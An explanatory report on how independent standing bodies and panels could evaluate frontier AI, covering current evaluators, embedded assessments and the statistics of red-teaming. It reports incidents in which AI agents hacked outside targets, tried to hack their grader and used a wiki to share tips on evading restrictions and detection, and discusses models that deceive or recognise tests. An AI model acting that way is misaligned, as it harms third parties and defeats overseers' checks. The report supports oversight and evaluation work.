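# Independent third-party evaluation bodies for frontier AI: how they could be set up and what a first pilot would need

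## What is an independent evaluation body, and who tests frontier AI today?

An independent evaluation body for frontier AI is an organisation, separate from the companies that build AI systems, that examines those systems and reports what it finds. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. Third-party evaluation is any assessment of a system or its safeguards by people who do not work for its developer, the company that builds it.

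A few dozen organisations worldwide already do such evaluations, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on outside checking. Also in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary, and no uniform rules govern how evaluators work. One proposal for improving this is to set up permanent organisations, known as standing bodies, with their own members, rules and budget, in which panels of evaluators jointly judge AI systems.

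### What evaluators examine

Most outside testing measures capabilities (what a system can do), especially those that could cause large-scale harm. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill by hiding a "flag" in a computer system and having the model try to find it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this method, along with question sets and studies with human volunteers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for abilities that could speed up AI research, and found that these abilities became harder to measure as they grew.

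Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures that keep a capable system from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests. To test alignment, or whether a system behaves as people intend, they look for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. A fourth subject is company practices, including how well a developer protects its models from theft, how its staff use unreleased systems and how its managers decide on a release. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that evaluators concentrated on capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, and paid comparatively little attention to safeguards or company practices.

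Developers' own safety frameworks typically work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of firms that build frontier models. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An error in the capability tests can therefore carry into the judgement about safeguards. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings in which the tests took place. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

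### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. They use "verification" only for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about the amount of computing power used in training.

Red-teaming is narrower and more hostile. Testers look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or misbehave. AISI has experts either work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The work takes so much human effort that testers usually try each scenario only once.

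In an audit, a qualified party formally examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that it can assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The auditor therefore needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing frontier AI, because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. In its first year, AISI similarly judged the science too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, accept that auditing in their full sense does not exist yet. For now, much of what outsiders conclude about frontier AI is expert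 judgement based on incomplete evidence.

### Panels and group evaluation

A panel is a fixed group of evaluators who judge the same evidence under a set procedure. A group evaluation is one whose result is the panel's combined judgement.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model's safeguards are good enough for public release. The standard is that no more than one in a hundred determined attempts by an untrained person should extract usable help with a chemical weapon. Five experts each receive the same evidence: the developer's claim, the design of its tests, the records of every attempt and a report from red-teamers who tried to break the safeguards. The developer counts two successes in 300 attempts, a rate of 0.67%. One expert, a statistician, points out that a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, twice the limit. Another, a chemist, thinks the developer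 marked several harmful answers as harmless. The other three find that the model meets the standard. A rule that everyone knew in advance then combines the five judgements into one result.

In this example, the red-teamers supply evidence and the panel weighs it. The standing body is the organisation that appoints the five panel members, keeps the rules and records, and can apply the same procedure to a rival developer's model the following year.

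### Who examines frontier AI at the end of 2026

Private evaluators have no general legal power to inspect a developer, so they need the developer's agreement. Brundage and colleagues found that the contracts are usually custom and confidential.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US research non-profit founded in 2022 by Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, it tests how much AI systems can do without a human directing each step, and whether they behave in ways that could undermine safety measures. Apollo Research, a private research organisation, studies whether models try to subvert the alignment or controls their developers gave them, which is also the subject of its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a US charity, investigates model behaviour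 and builds open tools for doing so. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on how outside audits should run, and its staff led *Frontier AI Auditing*. SecureBio, another non-profit, specialises in biological risk.

Commercial firms have joined them. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, has an agreement with Anthropic that covers model evaluations and adversarial testing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

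Some governments have their own testers. AISI is a British government body that tests models before release in cooperation with their developers. Its American counterpart, long known as CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no statute of its own, but a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Developers also take part in US government testing voluntarily. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI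 Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of access before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has a firmer legal basis. The Act empowers the Commission to evaluate these models itself or through independent experts, who may come from its scientific panel. The Commission also buys outside expertise. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will spend three years helping it monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

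In the United States, a bill before the House of Representatives could open another route. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies officially approved to check AI systems. The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

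### From invitation to published summary

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most third-party evaluators have tested models through external interfaces shortly before release. In a newer arrangement called embedded assessment, outsiders get access inside the company similar to an employee's. Both kinds of engagement follow mostly the same steps.

The developer picks the evaluator and can also vet the individuals involved. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), much of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to a few outsiders who can then publish reasoned conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in December 2026, in which OpenAI must approve each evaluator who will work on its premises and can screen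 them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Launch dates also limit the scope and timing of evaluations. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to evaluate it in five business days, reduced the scope of its work, and then received four, NPR found from SecureBio's own disclosure. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, under which evaluators state the conditions they worked in. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

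The developer then decides what the evaluators may see. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests. It can ask for more during the evaluation, and OpenAI will decide each request.

Evaluators have the most freedom in the testing itself. AISI described three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, one to two weeks of tests with some manual work, and several weeks of full expert red-teaming for models that cause concern in the earlier rounds. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio ran its own knowledge tests on a near-final version of the model and gave it multi-step tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI tools.

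A draft then goes to the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and that it made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still state its main conclusions on risk and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence.

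The last step is publishing the results. SecureBio posted a summary and a full report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In other cases, the public learns about an evaluation mainly from the developer's "system card", a document that accompanies a new model and may give few details about the evaluation method. In a voluntary engagement, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

### What developers ask outsiders to do

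The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts third-party assessment into three functions. It treats such assessment as something developers may use where they find it helpful, but its categories are useful because they call for different degrees of independence.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Outsiders may rerun key tests, review whether the tests measure what the developer claims, or trace the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, which the Forum calls a holistic review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Transluce's pilot is also confirmation, because it examines the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

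Robustness means testing a safety claim with different methods from the developer's. The assessor may choose its own tests or attack the safeguards directly. Examples include SecureBio's pre-release work and much of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI. In that pilot, six people will spend four months looking for subversion in training, evaluations and internal use.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or labour it lacks. For example, Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for that work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish. Such work can make a model safer without giving the public an independent verdict on it.

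A panel's task would most resemble confirmation, because its members would judge whether a fixed body of evidence supports a stated claim. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this kind of work has a weakness, because the outcome of a holistic review varies with the reviewers' expertise and analytical framework. When only one team reviews a developer's report, readers cannot tell how much the choice of team affected the verdict.

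Comparing developers is even harder. The Forum attributes this to a lack of technical standards, which leaves each assessor to design its own study, and Brundage and colleagues add that most assessments are one-off snapshots of systems that keep changing. Some common practices are forming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has issued guidance for third-party evaluators, and AISI expects agreement on such practices to make evaluations easier to compare. The closest thing to a common examination is the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It was a one-month pilot by one organisation and depended on the four companies' consent.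 The field still lacks permanent panels that judge the same systems by the same procedure.

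## Why build standing bodies?

The argument for making evaluators independent is that developers should not grade their own work. The arguments for making them permanent are that a team hired for a single assessment takes its knowledge away when it leaves, produces results that nobody can compare with the next team's, loses weeks negotiating access, and is not available when something goes wrong. The evidence for independence is much stronger than the evidence for permanence.

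### The incidents and pledges of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later found an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions and detection.

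Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing AI development, the Hugging Face incident and the increasing help AI systems give in building their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the agents in the incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too. He partly blamed poor filtering of broken training environments for these, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

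The essay came out on 12 September, three days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei asked every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check safety practices and report incidents, and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Infobae reported that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of the internal risk teams. Amodei based the idea on banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

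Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly pledged to adopt "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Elon Musk of xAI sided with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writing that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but thought the details needed work.

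On 29 September the White House published the accord that six companies had signed. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it calls for four layers of control at each company: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The one-page accord leaves open the possibility that these voluntary steps become law. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how the committee would work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

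By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had named its own four assessors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. Outsiders therefore have much better access than a year earlier. But a permanent evaluator inside one company is different from a permanent body that examines several. Each signatory of the accord brings in its own evaluator, and although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, the four layers include no shared evaluator or procedure.

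### Should developers grade their own work?

Critics were comparing AI companies' self-evaluation to students grading their own work before the incidents. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded AVERI in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not grade their own homework, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. Even a developer acting in good faith has many chances to favour itself when it chooses the test, runs it, interprets the result and profits from the release, and readers cannot see most of them.

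The best numbers on the subject come from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They collected 186 reports that developers published with a model release and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on how much it disclosed about seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context.

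Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap appeared in all seven subjects after the researchers adjusted for differences between developers, countries and years. The odds of a higher score were roughly nine to a hundred times lower for a developer's report, depending on the subject. Ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers suggested why. One interviewee said evaluations run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

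The gap is this large partly because of how the researchers found their sources. They searched for papers that evaluate models on particular subjects, such as bias, and those papers almost inevitably give details about their subject. A developer's launch report covers the model as a whole and scores zero on each subject it omits. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, so a bad evaluation described in detail can still score well. Reuel and colleagues left out the joint reports that developers produce with AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because those deal with other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study is good evidence that developers under-report what does not help them, but it does not measure how well they test for catastrophic risks.

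It also found that third parties without access could not fill the gaps when developers did not disclose training costs, energy use or information on data workers, because only developers hold reliable figures on these. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned the conditions of data workers, and outside researchers published almost nothing on them either.

A developer also has an interest in how the public understands an accident. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. According to Calvin, the letter said that incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and Anthropic later walked the letter back. Whether or not that explanation was right, Congress at first had to rely on the company's own diagnosis.

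All this supports independent evaluation with access to inside information, but it gives much less support for making the evaluation bodies permanent. Most of the outside work in Reuel and colleagues' sample was academic papers and public leaderboards, and a researcher can write a good paper about a model without belonging to a standing body.

### What permanence would add

The first advantage people claim for a permanent body is that it retains what it learns. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares how nine industries and product types arrange their audits. In aviation, healthcare and some kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies with continued access to companies' information learned enough to write more standardised guidelines, which over time allowed private auditors to take over work the public bodies had done. A team that leaves after six weeks under a confidential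 contract cannot easily contribute to that process.

Existing evaluators such as METR and AISI are already permanent organisations and can retain knowledge of their own work. Knowledge is lost when it isn't passed from one organisation to another. A new body would solve this only if it kept usable records and shared its methods. Private insiders do not always have a reason to share, and Stein and colleagues cite the auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal.

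Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and favours permanent oversight inside the companies, concedes that the familiarity evaluators gain through long relationships makes them effective but also less willing to challenge the companies. He suggests rotating evaluators. A standing body could do this by replacing its members at fixed intervals while keeping its rules and records, although it would lose some knowledge with each departure.

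A stronger argument for standing bodies is that they could compare models over time, which developers' own reports do not do. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported in detail on bias and harm for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The samples are small (five models in the first period and eleven in the second) and the mix of developers changed, but the decline also appeared when the researchers followed individual companies. Outside researchers fill these gaps unevenly because they concentrate on the most popular models.

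A permanent body could decide in advance which developers and questions to cover, and return to them every year. It could also keep some of the claims and test records it had already judged, and have new members judge them again to check whether its standards had drifted. Permanence alone would not make results comparable from year to year. If the body changed its tests, members and threshold at the same time, a better score the next year might be little evidence that a developer had improved.

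Comparable results would matter more if companies agreed to limit their pace of development, since each would want proof that its rivals were complying. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making such commitments verifiable. In the essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that these evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. A rival would have more reason to trust such a check if the same body examined both companies using the same procedure.

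Evaluators often learn of a release too late to spend the first week negotiating access terms on confidentiality, computer security and background checks. A standing body could settle these terms once with each developer, and its members could get any security clearance before they needed it. Stein and colleagues similarly propose that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts and use framework agreements to appoint them faster. A standing body would plausibly save time, but the estimate of weeks is a guess that a pilot would have to test by recording how long each step takes.

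Standing terms would also leave the developer to decide when the work starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that only a legal mandate would change this. An agreement could set a minimum period for each evaluation, but in a voluntary scheme a company under commercial pressure can withdraw.

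The most persuasive reason to build standing bodies is that incidents happen without notice. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a new review, in addition to regular assessments. Leicht complained that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach got six days and then had to explain publicly how much they had not been allowed to do. He wants the US government to be able to send someone into a company who "can come back with a report on what happened". A standing body with members on call, access agreed in advance and a rule for preserving records could start within a day or so, whereas a new team would first have to negotiate a contract.

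A rapid-response panel would still have to know that something had happened. OpenAI did not disclose the takeover of the German wiki until outsiders found it, so a panel that waited to be notified would have done nothing. Rapid response therefore also requires either a duty on the developer to notify the body or evaluators who are already inside, such as those conducting the on-site investigations described in a later section. Someone would also need to gather the logs and interview staff before the panel had anything to judge. The panel would contribute afterwards, when people disagree about whether an incident was a configuration error or a sign of something worse.

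### Public body, private firm or something between

Even if these arguments succeed, a government could do the work itself or leave it to the market. Stein and colleagues offer a three-step method for choosing. They derived it from American practice in areas such as aircraft certification, radio equipment, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants, and from the European Union's audits of large online platforms.

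The first step is to assess how critical the audit is. An audit is critical when the possible harm is large, the risks are poorly understood, checking is expensive or invasive, and the auditor has to see sensitive information. Independence then matters more than cost, and the auditor should be a public body or an expert appointed by one. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

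The second step is to assess efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them at reasonable cost. Private parties do most of the testing of new radio devices because there are thousands of them, which would overwhelm a government laboratory. Frontier AI has few developers, so a slower, more careful public process is more practical. The third step is to use the answers to choose a type of auditor: a public body, a publicly appointed expert, an auditor selected by the company, or the company's own staff.

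Stein and colleagues apply the method to AI and recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the tests require access to a model's internal workings or other sensitive information. They would leave most reviews of company governance and security, along with standard question-and-answer tests, to private auditors under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff, since a single threat could require up to a dozen auditors.

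A small independent body cannot do all of that. But Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different organisations can handle each stage. A panel of five or ten people could judge the evidence and rely on AISI, METR or a specialist laboratory for the testing. It would fit best among the publicly appointed experts, a category they say could include academics and civil society without much change to their results. If the developer chose the panel, the same panel would fall into the weaker category of company-selected auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. A later section therefore discusses who appoints and pays the members.

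Stein and colleagues observed who does the auditing in each industry and assumed that arrangements work well when they suit the risks. They did not measure whether those arrangements prevented harm, so their nine cases are a reasonable guide to where a panel belongs but cannot show that one would succeed.

### Do existing organisations already do this?

The most practical objection is that new bodies would duplicate existing ones. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI already have staff, methods and working relationships with developers. Qualified people are scarce and have often had contact with the companies during their careers, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR. A new organisation might simply hire people away from places where they already do useful work.

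Leicht argues for strengthening existing evaluators. He thinks the US government lacks the expertise to oversee frontier developers directly. Its AI centre is caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department, and expertise built in one agency could go to waste if another wins control of AI policy. Outside organisations can work for whichever agency is in charge. But he also thinks the field is "not quite an ecosystem yet". In his view, METR comes closest to doing the whole job, and neither a government nor the public can reasonably depend on one organisation never making a mistake.

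The best reply is that panels would do a different job. Today one organisation usually runs the tests and also decides what they mean, whereas a panel could weigh evidence from several evaluators. But this justifies a new function more than a new institution, because an existing non-profit, university or association of evaluators could host the panel, provided that the host did not also produce the evidence under review. The objection is a good reason to keep the first bodies small and borrow their members part-time, and doing so would mostly answer it.

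### Are panels too slow?

Suppose a leading company releases a major model every two months, or about every 43 business days. An evaluation that takes 20 business days, which is often necessary according to AEF-1, would use up nearly half of that time before a panel had read anything. The panel might deliver its verdict just as the next model replaced the one it had assessed. Brundage and colleagues, who support outside audits, accept that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

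Release dates may not even be the right deadline for evaluations. Leicht points out that a week after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users, the company revealed that it was already using a better model internally. A body that examined only public releases would have missed that model.

Part of the answer is to give panels the questions that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments of areas such as governance and safety culture, automated monitoring of fast-changing software, and extra reviews after major changes. Leicht likewise wants evaluators to oversee the whole company, since many of the worst risks come from training decisions that managers make long before release. A panel could judge every six months whether a developer's method for testing dangerous capabilities is sound, while faster teams apply the method to each model.

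Developers could also delay releases to allow time for review. Amodei describes pacing as ensuring that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties confirm this. If companies took that time, a three-week panel would be a small part of it. For now, companies set their own timetables, so a panel cannot reliably judge every new model before release. It can still judge methods, safety claims that apply to several models, and incidents.

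### Would a stamp of approval create false confidence?

A favourable verdict from a respected body could make people trust a system more than the evidence warrants. Executives might cite it to justify a release, customers might stop asking questions, and legislators might conclude that the problem was under control. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The White House accord already promises that its four layers together will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*), although no one had shown that outside evaluators could justify that promise when it was made.

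Third-party audits of frontier AI can't yet support strong conclusions. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are a separate source of error, which would remain even if the company were more honest.

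A body can reduce the danger by how it reports its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each conclusion state its level of assurance and its assumptions, and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A panel could also rule only on specific claims, such as whether a set of tests supports the stated limit on harmful answers, and refuse to call any system "safe". It could publish how many members disagreed and why. These measures would help careful readers, and relying on developers' own assurances carries the same danger with less scrutiny.

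Even so, this objection is harder to answer than the other two. A panel can avoid most duplication by staying small, and it can avoid release deadlines by choosing less urgent questions, but it cannot control how others interpret or describe its verdict. A company can leave out ten pages of conditions and say only that independent experts reviewed its model. A good reputation would make the problem worse, because people would trust a mistaken approval from a respected permanent body more than one from an unknown team. Before anyone uses its verdicts to approve a release, a pilot should therefore measure how often its panels are wrong and check what readers believe after seeing a verdict.

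## How does a panel's evaluation differ from red-teaming by individuals?

Individual red-teamers search for a model's failures, and a single example, such as a transcript of the model giving dangerous instructions, proves that a failure can happen. A panel judges evidence that other people have gathered. Its members grade how serious a failure is, how likely it is to cause harm, or how well the developer has controlled it, and give their reasons.

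Developers already separate red-teaming from evaluation to some extent. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told a workshop in October 2024 that the company uses outside red-teamers to discover new risks and stress-test its systems, and separately asks specialists to assess particular subjects. The two jobs are harder to separate when red-teamers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful behaviour, because someone must judge what counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", but argue that success rates often cannot support the claim that one system is safer than another.

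### Adding searchers and adding judges

If ten testers work independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so the group has a 65% chance of finding it. With thirty testers, the chance is 96%. In general, *n* independent testers who each have a chance *p* of finding the flaw have a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding it as a group. Only one of them has to succeed, so adding a tester of modest ability can still raise the chance of discovery.

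Extra judges help by averaging out error. If individual estimates of a risk scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, averaging four independent estimates reduces the standard deviation to 10 points, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 5. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many judges. Adding a weak judge can make the group's answer worse, unlike adding a weak tester.

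Both calculations assume independence, which is hard to achieve. Suppose each tester has a 20% chance of finding each flaw in one half of a system's flaws, and nobody in the group would think to look for the other half. The average chance is still 10%, but ten testers now have a 45% chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw, and adding more testers like them can't raise that above 50%.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early large red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from a range of models. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. The researchers saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, and in their own informal testing they found successful types of attack that were missing from the published data.

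A red team's members and instructions both affect what it looks for. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports a concern that teams without diverse members will leave some harms unexplored. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then varied the instructions in 22,500 automated attacks on five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under test. They conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover.

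Judges can also share a mistake, and averaging does not remove it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a security flaw that did not exist. AI agents probably share more blind spots than human experts from different fields, but a panel whose members all trained in the same place could have the same problem.

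### What a clean result shows

When testers find no failures, the strength of the evidence depends on how they chose their tests. If a system fails at a true rate *p* in independent random trials, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate after *n* random trials with no failures. This result is called the rule of three.

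For example, 300 clean trials, meaning trials without a successful attempt, support a bound of 1%. The developer in the earlier example, whose standard was one successful attempt in a hundred, would have needed that many to show at this level of confidence that it met the standard. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formalizes this limit. For a given safety threshold and a maximum feasible number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a result of zero is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

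Statisticians can extend this reasoning to failures not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that updates an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure as testing proceeds. The developer can stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method requires inputs drawn independently from the same distribution.

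Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, learn from each attempt, and concentrate on whatever seems to work. This helps them find rare failures much more efficiently than random testing would. In simulated driving and humanoid movement, the adversarial search in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one setting and 3,100 times fewer in the other. But it is hard to estimate a failure rate from inputs chosen this way. The success rate of chosen attacks will usually overstate how often ordinary users encounter the failure, and 300 unsuccessful attacks do not show that a more skilled attacker would fail 99% of the time.

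Published failure rates of zero can be even less informative. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared selected reports from several developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 tries at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 tries in its Gemini report, depending on difficulty. If a developer reports 0% without a denominator, there might still have been failures, because the developer may have rounded.

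The number of tries can also greatly change the success rate. An earlier study found that a small Llama 2 model complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model 50 tries at each request and counted a success if it complied at least once. The rate rose to 83%. Their settings and scoring system differed somewhat from the earlier study's, but most of the increase plausibly came from the extra tries. Many of the requests were also harmless on inspection, such as a question about using adult dating apps. A panel that saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that they came from different models.

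### How much do individuals disagree?

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate the success of the attack in each of 1,000 conversations on a five-point scale. Agreement among the attacker and the reviewers was 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. Some attacks needed specialist knowledge to assess. For example, a person without training in chemistry cannot easily tell whether a recipe would work. The researchers did not know whether the crowdworkers had such knowledge.

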